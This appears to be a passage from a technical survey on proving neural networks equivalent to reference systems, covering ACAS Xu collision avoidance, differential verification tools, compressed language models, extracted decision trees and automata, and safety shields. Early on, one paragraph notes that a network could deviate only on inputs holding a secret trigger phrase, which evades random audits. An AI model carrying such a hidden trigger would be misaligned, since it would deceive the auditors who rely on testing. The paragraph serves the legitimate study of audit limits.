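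The formula also applies to a controller that acts repeatedly, with time steps in place of layers. K then measures how much the difference between two nearby states of the plant grows or shrinks at each step. If K is 0.5, earlier errors shrink, and when each step adds an error of 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.02. If K is above 1, a small error in each command can lead to a large difference after a minute.

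### The same top choice

Sometimes only the system's choice of action affects the world. If L chooses the same action as R in every state they can reach, both follow the same course, however much their scores differ.

The scores matter again if another part of the system uses them. ACAS Xu's sensors can't locate the other aircraft exactly, so the system averages the scores over several possible states before choosing. Suppose two states are equally likely. R scores left and right at 10 and 0 in the first state and at 0 and 1 in the second, so left has the higher average, 5 to 0.5. L scores them at 1 and 0 in the first state and at 0 and 10 in the second. L ranks the two turns in the same order as R in each state, but right has the higher average, 5 to 0.5.

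### Agreement on a random sample

If L and R disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent trials all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 trials, this falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.03 per cent, so an auditor who sees no disagreement can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than that. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies when some trials show disagreement, gives a looser bound here of about 1.4 per cent.

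As with the reactor simulations, the result holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. Suppose L differs from R only on inputs that contain a certain phrase, which are one in a million. L would pass the test 99 times out of 100, but anyone who knew the phrase could trigger the fault at will.

### ACAS Xu: from tables to networks

Engineers have tried several of these links on the same reference in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system takes in the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft (the intruder), along with its own aircraft's speed, its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It then either reports that the way is clear or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

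The reference is a set of lookup tables. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, with probabilities for what happens after each action and penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. They used this model to compute a score for each piece of advice at every point on a grid of possible encounters. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and picks the advice with the best score.

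The original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid reduced them to just over 2 gigabytes, but Julian and colleagues wanted less than 120 megabytes so that the system could run on older certified hardware, and their networks needed 2.4 megabytes. In millions of simulated encounters, the networks did better than the tables on most measures of safety and efficiency. They think this is because a network's output varies smoothly, while a table's jumps from one grid point to the next.

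Average agreement can hide where the networks go wrong. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the widely used public networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the table entry was that the way was clear, but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when the entry was a turn. Part of this gap may come from a mismatch between versions of the tables, since Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, whereas the tables that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states in all.

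Early verification work dealt with single decisions. Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks, such as whether they order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Each turn changes the situation the system next advises on, so a series of reasonable turns can still end in a collision. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) went further. They worked out from the aircraft's motion where each piece of advice is safe, then used Reluplex to look for advice outside those regions.

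### Testing the whole encounter

A closed-loop analysis follows the controller and the aircraft together over time. Julian and Kochenderfer carried one out on two simplified systems they had made public, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, used a verification tool to find all the advice the networks could give in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until no new cells appeared. The analysis of HorizontalCAS covered 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time.

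Neither system could reach a collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result for HorizontalCAS assumed that the protected aircraft flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and that both turned at exactly the expected rates. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, the proof failed until they retrained the networks to give warnings earlier. It also failed when they allowed for position errors of up to 5 per cent. A failed proof does not show that a collision can happen, because the method overestimates what the aircraft can do.

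The original HorizontalCAS networks disagreed with their table on about one state in 50. Julian and Kochenderfer proved the networks safe directly, without using the table, so they did not need to show that these disagreements were harmless.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the larger ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, rounded those states to a grid, and ran the networks on them to check whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the group. If a chain of these steps stretched back to an intruder still out of range, more than 60,760 feet away, it revealed a possible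 collision, which they then replayed without the rounding.

They made the conditions easy for the networks, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with advice and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They still found real collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, a slow aircraft had already moved out of the path of a much faster one behind it, and the networks turned it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

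A third case is harder to interpret. The protected aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second when an intruder approached from its left at 1,113 feet per second. The networks commanded a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented this. The choice of turn also contributed to the collision, since a weak left turn begun at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart, based on the starting positions and speeds they list.

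Random testing would probably have missed most of this. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at a constant altitude, they found about one collision in every 88,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs would find none about nine times out of ten. The auditor would then correctly conclude that the rate was below 0.03 per cent, but the system could still steer an aircraft into a collision. Even 150 million runs at constant altitude produced no collision in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

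The collision rate also depends heavily on how the intruder flies. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million simulations for each of several conditions. Collisions occurred in 8 runs per million when the intruder flew straight and in roughly 400 to 600 when it held a constant turn.

Bak and Tran proved that no collision was possible, but only if the protected aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the system rounded its inputs before passing them to the networks. They suggest building the rounding into the aircraft so that it flies with the same system that was certified. Each network would then behave like a large lookup table, and an auditor could check it by running it on every rounded input.

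### Falling back on the tables

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the tables as the standard of correct behaviour and built a hybrid that follows them. They divided the encounters into boxes with grid points at the corners. They then used verification tools to check, for each box, whether any advice the network could give inside it was advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If a box failed, they stored the table's entries for it in a "safety net". In flight, the hybrid checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current state is outside the stored boxes.

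The hybrid is linked to the reference by refinement. In about 87 per cent of the boxes, every corner has the same advice, and the hybrid must give that advice. In the others, it may give the advice of any corner, even if the nearest grid point would give something else. Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes to check.

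In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built public versions for the simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They ran their networks on every grid point and stored each wrong answer in a table. This method can make even a poor network match the reference, but a poor network needs a bigger table of corrections. Their best designs got at least 97 per cent of the points right. The hybrid of network and corrections was nearly a thousand times smaller than the full table for the horizontal system, and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

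This check establishes identical outputs at the grid points but not between them. That is enough if the hybrid first rounds each input to the nearest grid point, because the original tables do the same. Without rounding, the network could give unchecked answers between the points.

Boniol and colleagues convert each table into binary decision diagrams instead of using a network. The diagrams reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store identical branches only once. They give the same advice as the tables at every grid point. But they keep only the winning advice, not the scores, so they cannot average over uncertain positions or add scores for several intruders, as the original system can.

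### Have the tables passed the same test?

Both hybrids leave open whether the tables prevent collisions. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, as did Julian and Kochenderfer. Julian and colleagues included the tables in their comparison but relied on simulations, which can miss rare collisions. There appears to be no published closed-loop proof for the horizontal tables, and no published collision search like Bak and Tran's.

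The way the designers made the tables does not ensure that they would pass closed-loop verification. As Julian and Kochenderfer point out, the underlying model balances reducing the risk of a collision against limiting alerts, while a closed-loop proof must rule out collisions entirely. A table can be optimal under the model and still allow a collision that is very unlikely under that model. There is some evidence that this concern is realistic from the sister system for airliners, which advises climbs and descents. Researchers who worked with its developers proved in which configurations each piece of advice is safe, then found cases where the tables' advice conflicted with the theorem.

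The tables have also changed over time. Bak and Tran examined networks from an early prototype, but the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE had a finished ACAS Xu standard up for approval in September 2020 (RTCA, 2021). The collisions are therefore not evidence against the standardised system.

The source of the prototype's faults would be fairly simple to find, because Bak and Tran's method only requires running the controller on rounded states, which is as easy with a table as with a network. If the prototype's tables avoided collisions from the same starting positions, the compression would have caused the collisions. If the tables also led to collisions, a hybrid that reproduced their advice exactly would lead to the same collisions.

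## How can one neural network be proved equivalent to another?

An auditor can compare a network with a lookup table one entry at a time, but not with another network, which has no entries. This case is common because developers often test a large network and then deploy an altered version of it. They may prune it by removing weights or whole neurons, quantize it by storing its numbers with fewer digits, or retrain it. The original is the reference R, the altered version is the learned system L, and the auditor has to determine how much L's behaviour can differ from R's.

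L and R are ε-equivalent on D if, for every input x in D and every output i,

|Lᵢ(x) − Rᵢ(x)| ≤ ε

They are top-1 equivalent on D if both give the highest score to the same output for every x in D.

Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent or top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for top-1 equivalence, and earlier work had proved it for ε-equivalence. A single input can refute equivalence, but every known method of proving it takes exponential time in the worst case, so comparing two networks is in theory as hard as verifying one from scratch. In practice, L and R often have nearly the same weights, which specialised tools exploit.

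### Subtracting outputs and tracking differences

The simplest method joins the two networks into one. Both halves receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary verifier can then bound the difference. One way is interval analysis, which replaces each number with a range and computes each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons that feed into it.

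A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose R has two neurons, L is a copy with rounded weights, and x lies between −1 and 1:

R(x) = ReLU(2.1x) + ReLU(−0.9x)

L(x) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

R's neurons have the ranges [0, 2.1] and [0, 0.9], and L's have the ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1], so each network's output lies in [0, 3]. Subtracting one output range from the other bounds the difference between the outputs to [−3, 3]. This bound is useless because it ignores that both networks receive the same input, and so allows R to output 3 while L outputs 0.

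Differential verification pairs each neuron in R with its counterpart in L and bounds the difference between them. Before the ReLU, the first pair differs by 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the first pair still differs by at most 0.1 afterwards. The second pair also differs by 0.1x. Adding the two ranges shows that the difference in outputs lies in [−0.2, 0.2], which is 15 times tighter than the first bound.

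The true range is [−0.1, 0.1], because only one neuron in each network is above zero at a time. A tool can find this range by splitting the inputs at zero. The second pair of neurons contributes nothing when x is positive, and the first pair contributes nothing when x is negative.

In a deeper network, the next layer scales the difference it inherits and adds some of its own. If R multiplies a value r by weight a, and L multiplies the matching value l by weight b, then

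a·r − b·l = b·(r − l) + (a − b)·r

Suppose the next layer multiplies the output by 1.1 in R and by 1 in L. The difference then lies in 1 × [−0.2, 0.2] + 0.1 × [0, 3], which is [−0.2, 0.5]. Joining the networks would give [−3, 3.3]. The previous section's error formula for layers has the same two parts, but it assumes every error is as large as possible and in the worst direction. Differential tools instead keep each difference as an expression in x as long as they can, so that 0.1x at one neuron can cancel −0.1x at another.

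### The first tools

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced the first tool of this kind in *ReluDiff*. As a basic test, they joined a network to an exact copy of itself and checked whether verifiers could prove that the two outputs never differ. ReluDiff proved this in less than a second. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, ran for several hours without an answer, and DeepPoly, another such verifier, cannot prove it because its approximations are too coarse.

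In a more realistic test, ReluDiff compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had been cut from 32 bits to 16. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, handwritten digit recognition, and recognizing people's activities from phone sensors. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds on how far the outputs could move, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. On one set of 42 ACAS Xu problems, ReluDiff finished in 47 seconds and ReluVal took over six hours. Both tools split the input region whenever their bounds were too loose, and ReluVal ended up with more than 66 million pieces, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff.

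Success depended heavily on how many inputs could vary. On the largest network, which had four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved all 100 bounds when three randomly chosen pixels of each image could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. When all 784 pixels could change by up to three shades of grey out of 255, it proved 22 of 100 within the half-hour limit for each.

These proofs also prove less than full ε-equivalence. ReluDiff bounds the change in only the expected answer's score. Another answer's score could rise by any amount, so the proofs do not show that L makes the same choice as R.

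ReluDiff loses precision when a neuron might be either on or off, because it then replaces the expression in x with a fixed range. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced these fixed ranges with sloping bounds that still depend on the inputs. It also introduced new symbols for the differences between the networks at some hidden neurons, so that errors could cancel in later layers. In the paper's worked example, subtracting separate bounds for the two networks gives [−21.83, 21.12], while ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56]. The sloping bounds narrow this to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding the new symbols narrows it further to [−1.65, 1.18]. On the full set of problems, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

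VeryDiff, a more recent tool by Teuber, Kern and colleagues, bounds every score. They tested it on ACAS Xu networks from which earlier researchers had pruned 5 to 30 per cent of the neurons, and gave it two minutes per problem on a desktop computer. Of 306 claims that the scores had moved by less than 0.05, VeryDiff proved 150 and refuted 153, or half, even though the set already excluded claims that could be refuted by checking a single central input.

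Equivalence was again harder to prove for image networks. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, 5 per cent of them pruned, VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 claims, refuted 62 and left 287 open. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, the fastest in a 2024 international competition, proved only 175 when given the joined networks, but it found 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62.

### Agreement on confident predictions

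Users of a classifier usually care about its choice, not its scores, but tracking differences does little to prove top-1 equivalence. Suppose that R scores one answer only slightly above another. Even a tight bound on the difference between R's and L's scores then allows L to rank the two answers the other way. A large input region usually contains such near-ties because it crosses the boundary between two answers. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences slowed these proofs down. Top-1 equivalence is also usually false on large regions, since pruning tends to shift the boundary at least slightly.

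They therefore require L to agree only where R is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which gives answer i the share

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If R gives answer a at least a share δ, every other answer b has at most 1 − δ. Dividing one share by the other and taking logarithms gives

z_a − z_b ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

When R gives its top choice 90 per cent confidence, that choice's score leads every other by at least 2.2. At 99 per cent, the lead is at least 4.6. By the margin rule, a choice made with 90 per cent confidence stays the same if no score changes by as much as 1.09. The requirement now allows the networks to differ, so a bound on that difference becomes useful.

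Teuber and colleagues tried to prove equivalence for small networks that classify jets of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Physicists want tiny networks for this task because the hardware has to decide in real time which collisions to keep. The networks had two to four layers of 20 to 80 neurons. The researchers pruned 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons, retrained the networks, and checked whether they agreed with the originals across input regions up to several standard deviations wide, far larger than the usual neighbourhood of one data point. The verifier VeryDiff certified 77 cases, while another verifier, α,β-CROWN, certified 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster.

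Some of these guarantees are very narrow. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where R's confidence was at least 99.99999 per cent. The value of any such guarantee also depends on R's confidence being well founded, because if R is confidently wrong about an input, the proof shows that L is wrong in the same way.

### Certificates that allow exceptions

A proof of ε-equivalence fails if even one input, however rare, breaks the bound. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other with at least a stated probability, such as 99.99 per cent, when the input varies at random within a region.

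SimCert does not estimate this probability by running the networks on samples. It tracks differences to find two linear functions of the input that enclose the gap between the networks, then calculates how often those functions could go beyond ε. Earlier work on single networks used Hoeffding's inequality for such calculations, which takes account only of how widely each input can range. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance σ²:

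P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Here Z is one of the linear functions, E[Z] is its average, and M is the most it can differ from that average. The bound is tight when the variance is small, as it tends to be when L is a lightly compressed copy of R.

In the paper's example, a single input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the gap lies between the lines 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the gap stays within 0.5 with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. Both figures are far below the true probability, which is at least about 0.78, because the upper line never reaches 0.5 and the lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.56. The inequalities are useful when there are too many inputs for this direct calculation.

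In their largest test, Li and colleagues compared image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons before and after pruning. They let 30 pixels of a colour photograph vary and measured how much each could change before the certificate failed, on a scale where 1 is a pixel's full range. For a network pruned by 5 per cent, the limit was 0.310 with NeuroDiff's worst-case bound. Accepting one exception in 10,000 raised the limit to 0.330 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.372 with Bernstein's. Over four levels of pruning, SimCert's regions extended 9 to 20 per cent further than the worst-case regions.

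That is a modest gain for giving up certainty. The probability also assumes that each pixel varies independently and uniformly, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, and an attacker would look for the exceptions. The certificate therefore has the same weakness as a random sample.

### Reusing the old proof

A developer who already has a proof about R may not need to link L to R. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) uses the proof about R to guide a direct proof of the same property for L.

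The solver proves a property by dividing the problem into cases according to which neurons are on and showing that a violation is impossible in each case. Often only a few neurons matter. For example, if a violation is impossible whenever the first neuron is off, the solver can ignore the state of all the others in that case. It reduces each case to the smallest set of neuron states that still rules out a violation. After compression, it checks whether each of these sets also rules out a violation in L, and searches again only where one does not.

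Quantizing ACAS Xu networks changed their weights only slightly, and at least 90 per cent of the arguments carried over in every case. Reusing them made the solver 14.1 times faster on average than starting from scratch. Fewer arguments carried over after pruning, which Li and Li tested by removing a fifth of the connections from eight digit classifiers, the largest with two layers of 100 neurons. At least 80 per cent carried over in about half of the cases, but fewer than 20 per cent did in one case out of six. The average speedup was 9.2, although reuse made three problems much slower to solve. These speedups are relative to a basic solver that Li and Li wrote themselves, and they acknowledge its overall performance may be unsatisfactory.

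If every case holds for L, the new proof does not depend on R, so R no longer has to be trusted. The method does not work if R's audit consisted only of tests, because there is no proof to reuse.

Other tools share work between many questions about a single network, such as whether changing any three pixels could alter how it classifies an image. They store a template, which is a set of ranges for the neurons in some middle layer from which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. If a new question produces ranges that fit inside the template, the tool can stop there. With n layers, a template at layer k, and a fraction ρ of questions that fit, the saving is at most

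ρ · (n − k) / n

If a template at the second of seven layers fits 80 per cent of questions, reusing it avoids 57 per cent of the work. But the tool must also build templates and compare questions with them, so reuse can take more time than it saves.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) measured when sharing proofs speeds up verification. They posed 750,000 verification questions about each of several networks with up to about 8,400 neurons. An existing method with fixed templates nearly doubled the speed in the best case, but slowed verification by 10 per cent on average where few questions fitted the templates. This often happened because different questions left different neurons undecided between on and off. A template wide enough to cover all the questions must leave all those neurons undecided, which usually makes it too loose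 to prove anything. Networks trained to be easy to certify generally shared proofs better than ordinary ones.

Das and colleagues' tool tries 200 sample questions first and switches templates off if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average and cut the slowdown to 1.6 per cent in cases where templates could not help. Proof sharing is therefore a useful time saving at best, even within one network. The tool must prove a template safe again when moving it to a compressed network, because compression changes the later layers.

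### What the user still has to trust

As with verifiers for single networks, the user can check a counterexample from a differential verifier but must trust a report of equivalence, even though the verifier is a complicated program.

A solver that records its reasoning would remove much of the need to trust it. Marabou produces proofs that a formally verified checker can confirm. It works on single networks, but a pair can be joined into one. For each combination of neuron states, the proof shows how to add inequalities to reach a contradiction. For example, adding y ≤ x, x ≤ 2 and 3 ≤ y gives 3 ≤ 2. The checker only has to repeat the additions and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

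Marabou is slower than VeryDiff because it does not track the differences between the two networks. When Teuber and colleagues ran it on the joined ACAS Xu networks, it proved 110 equivalences, while VeryDiff proved 150. On the problems that both solved, Marabou typically took 141 times as long. On the pruned digit classifier, Marabou proved 10 equivalences and VeryDiff proved 352. These runs used Marabou's default mode, which does not record proofs, and recording them would take more time.

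Even a checked proof usually assumes that networks calculate with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about three millionths larger gives a smaller result, 0.93749994. Rounding errors in whole networks can be large enough to invalidate safety proofs.

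If rounding changes each network's output by at most η, two networks that are ε-equivalent in exact arithmetic are (ε + 2η)-equivalent when run. But η is hard to determine. Rounded sums depend on the order of addition, so η can change with the hardware or software library.

Floating-point rounding error is most awkward for quantization, because quantization is itself a kind of rounding. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards so that its own rounding errors cannot make them too narrow, but Teuber and colleagues point out that this ignores rounding in the networks as they run. They know of no equivalence tool with a principled argument that its proofs still hold under floating-point execution, so they left quantized networks out of their tests.

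Verifying the program that runs the network would close the gap, but current tools are far from able to do it. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 pieces of network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict 11 per cent of the time, a wrong one 3 per cent, and no verdict in the remaining cases. They could not reliably handle more than one layer.

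The largest pair of networks in any of these comparisons, from SimCert's test, has 10,240 hidden neurons and about 23 million weights. Li and colleagues give no running times for it. According to Manino and colleagues, verifiers for single networks have handled more than a million neurons when checking properties such as resistance to small changes in an image.

### Changed answers in language models

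Large language models have billions of weights, and no one has proved a compressed one equivalent to its original. Li and colleagues list transformers as future work. Developers usually compare the two models' average accuracy on the same benchmark, but that average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

A compressed network can have the same accuracy as the original but make different mistakes. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21 per cent of the weights from one of the digit classifiers and retrained it, and its accuracy was 96.54 per cent both before and after. Each version therefore misclassifies 346 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. These could be the same 346 images or entirely different ones, in which case 346 answers changed from right to wrong and another 346 from wrong to right, 692 in all. In general, if compression changes a fraction s of the answers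 from right to wrong and a fraction r from wrong to right, accuracy changes by r − s, but the fraction of answers that changed between right and wrong is r + s.

In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found this pattern in compressed language models. Models with almost the same accuracy as their originals had lost and gained correct answers in similar numbers. The researchers call these changes flips and recommend reporting them alongside accuracy. The compressed models were also noticeably worse at writing free-form answers, which the accuracy scores had not shown.

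Small differences between two language models can add up in longer texts because each model writes one word fragment at a time and each choice affects the next. Once the models choose different fragments, they are continuing different texts. If a compressed model picks the same fragment as the original 99.9 per cent of the time, independently at each step, the chance that a 500-fragment answer matches throughout is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

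An auditor can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers by running both models on the same prompts. The prompts can therefore be a sample of real requests instead of a benchmark. The sampling bound is then an upper bound on how often the models disagree on similar requests, but not on how much harm a changed answer could do.

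## Can a network be replaced or vouched for by a program people can read?

A compressed network is as hard to read as the original, so a proof that the two are equivalent gives only as much assurance as the original's audit. Developers can instead fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a finite automaton or a short program, to imitate the network. People can read this surrogate if it is small, and solvers can often verify it. If the developer deploys the surrogate instead of the network, proofs about the surrogate cover the system in use. If the developer keeps the network and uses the surrogate to vouch for it, someone must also show that what was proved about the surrogate holds for the network.

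### Decision trees from control networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a control network into a decision tree. The tree chooses an action by a series of comparisons, such as whether a ball's speed is above a set number. Each path through the tree is a list of linear inequalities, which a solver can combine with the equations of the system being controlled.

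VIPER needs to know which action the network takes in each state s. It also needs Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in s and following the network afterwards, and V(s), the reward from following the network throughout. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches. The first round runs the network, and later rounds run the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
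3. Draw a sample from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. It has to run the trees because an imperfect tree reaches states that the network would avoid, and it needs examples of what to do there.

The weight in step 3 is the most reward that one wrong action could lose. Without it, counting agreements with the network can favour the worse controller, as Bastani and colleagues show with a corridor that has a prize just off its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The network walks left and turns off to reach the larger prize. A controller that always goes left agrees with the network in every state but one, yet it misses the turning and gets no reward. One that always goes right gets nearly the full reward, even though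 it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that won every point in the video game Pong, using positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels. An older method that weights all states equally needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

The researchers also verified a tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall. The tree had 31 nodes and appeared to play perfectly, but a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed this. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

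The original network did not lose from that position, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it loses from other positions. The proof is therefore useful only to someone who deploys the tree.

A surrogate can also inherit its teacher's faults. In another test, a network and the tree fitted to it both kept a pole balanced on a cart throughout every trial. But neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling towards the upright position, because the reward required only that the pole stay up. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to fit it to a classical controller instead of the network.

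Later work has extended VIPER and identified some of its limitations. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to settings with several interacting agents. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

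### Automata from recurrent networks

A decision tree takes one state at a time as input, whereas a recurrent network reads a sequence symbol by symbol and updates its internal state, a list of numbers, after each one. Its natural surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it fails.

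Running the network answers a membership query, but nothing answers an equivalence query directly. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible internal states into regions and treating each region as one state. They start with a single region and explore this automaton and L\*'s in parallel. When the two automata conflict, the researchers run the network on the strings involved. If L\*'s automaton is wrong, they return the misclassified string to L\* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains internal states that behave differently, so they split that region. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

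Every counterexample is genuine, because it has been checked against the network. Agreement between the automata is weaker evidence, since both can differ from the network in the same way. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement does not guarantee equivalence to the network.

The method is therefore better at refuting a network than at certifying it. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. In under two seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the search did not produce a usable surrogate. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

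Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probability to every string. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already proved this for two recurrent networks.

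The proof uses the fact that a recurrent network with exact fractions can simulate any computer program, because the digits of a single fraction can store a whole stack of data. Given a program, one can build a network that assigns probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to a string of n identical letters until the program halts, and a different probability once it does. An automaton with one state assigns exactly 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to every such string. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Limiting the strings to a maximum length makes equivalence decidable, but *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) shows that deciding it takes exponential time in the worst case.

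Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many internal states and the impossibility result does not strictly apply to them. This helps little in practice, because a network with 50 internal numbers of 32 bits each could have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

### Letting the verified program take over

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) state in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a safety proof for an extracted program does not automatically apply to the network, because the network may do things the program never does. In the three-premise argument, the proof establishes that the reference, here the program, has the property, but fitting the program on sampled states does not prove the link between the program and the network.

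Zhu and colleagues do not try to prove that the network resembles the program. They let the network act while it stays where the program can keep the system safe, and hand control to the program when it would leave. Their main example is a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. Imitating a network gave them the program

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

where a is the motor's action, η is the pendulum's angle and ω is how fast it is turning. To prove this program safe, they search for a function E of the pendulum's state that meets three conditions:

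- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

The states where E ≤ 0 form a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and the program never leaves it. The combined controller, which they call a shield, then works as follows at each step:

1. Use the equations of motion to predict the next state if the network's action goes ahead.
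2. If E ≤ 0 in the predicted state, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

The system starts inside the region. Each step either moves it to a state already predicted to be inside or applies the program, which cannot take it outside. The combined controller is therefore safe for as long as it runs.

The shield guarantees refinement because the combined system can only make moves that stay inside the region. The network does not have to approximate the program, so a badly trained network would be just as safe, although the program would have to intervene more often. The proof also holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network's weights.

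One linear rule is not always enough. When Zhu and colleagues required the pendulum to stay within 23 degrees of upright, they needed three rules, each with its own region. Their algorithm first tries to prove one rule safe for all starting states. If that fails, it keeps halving the set until the proof succeeds. It then picks a starting state that no region covers yet and repeats.

The network let this pendulum become unsafe in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs without the shield, and in none with it. The program intervened only 65 times in five million decisions. Across 15 control problems, eight of the networks failed at least once without a shield, and the shields prevented every failure. They usually added 2 to 10 per cent to the running time. The exception was an oscillator with 18 variables, whose network repeatedly brought it close to an unsafe state. Its shield added 21 per cent to the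 running time and intervened 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily.

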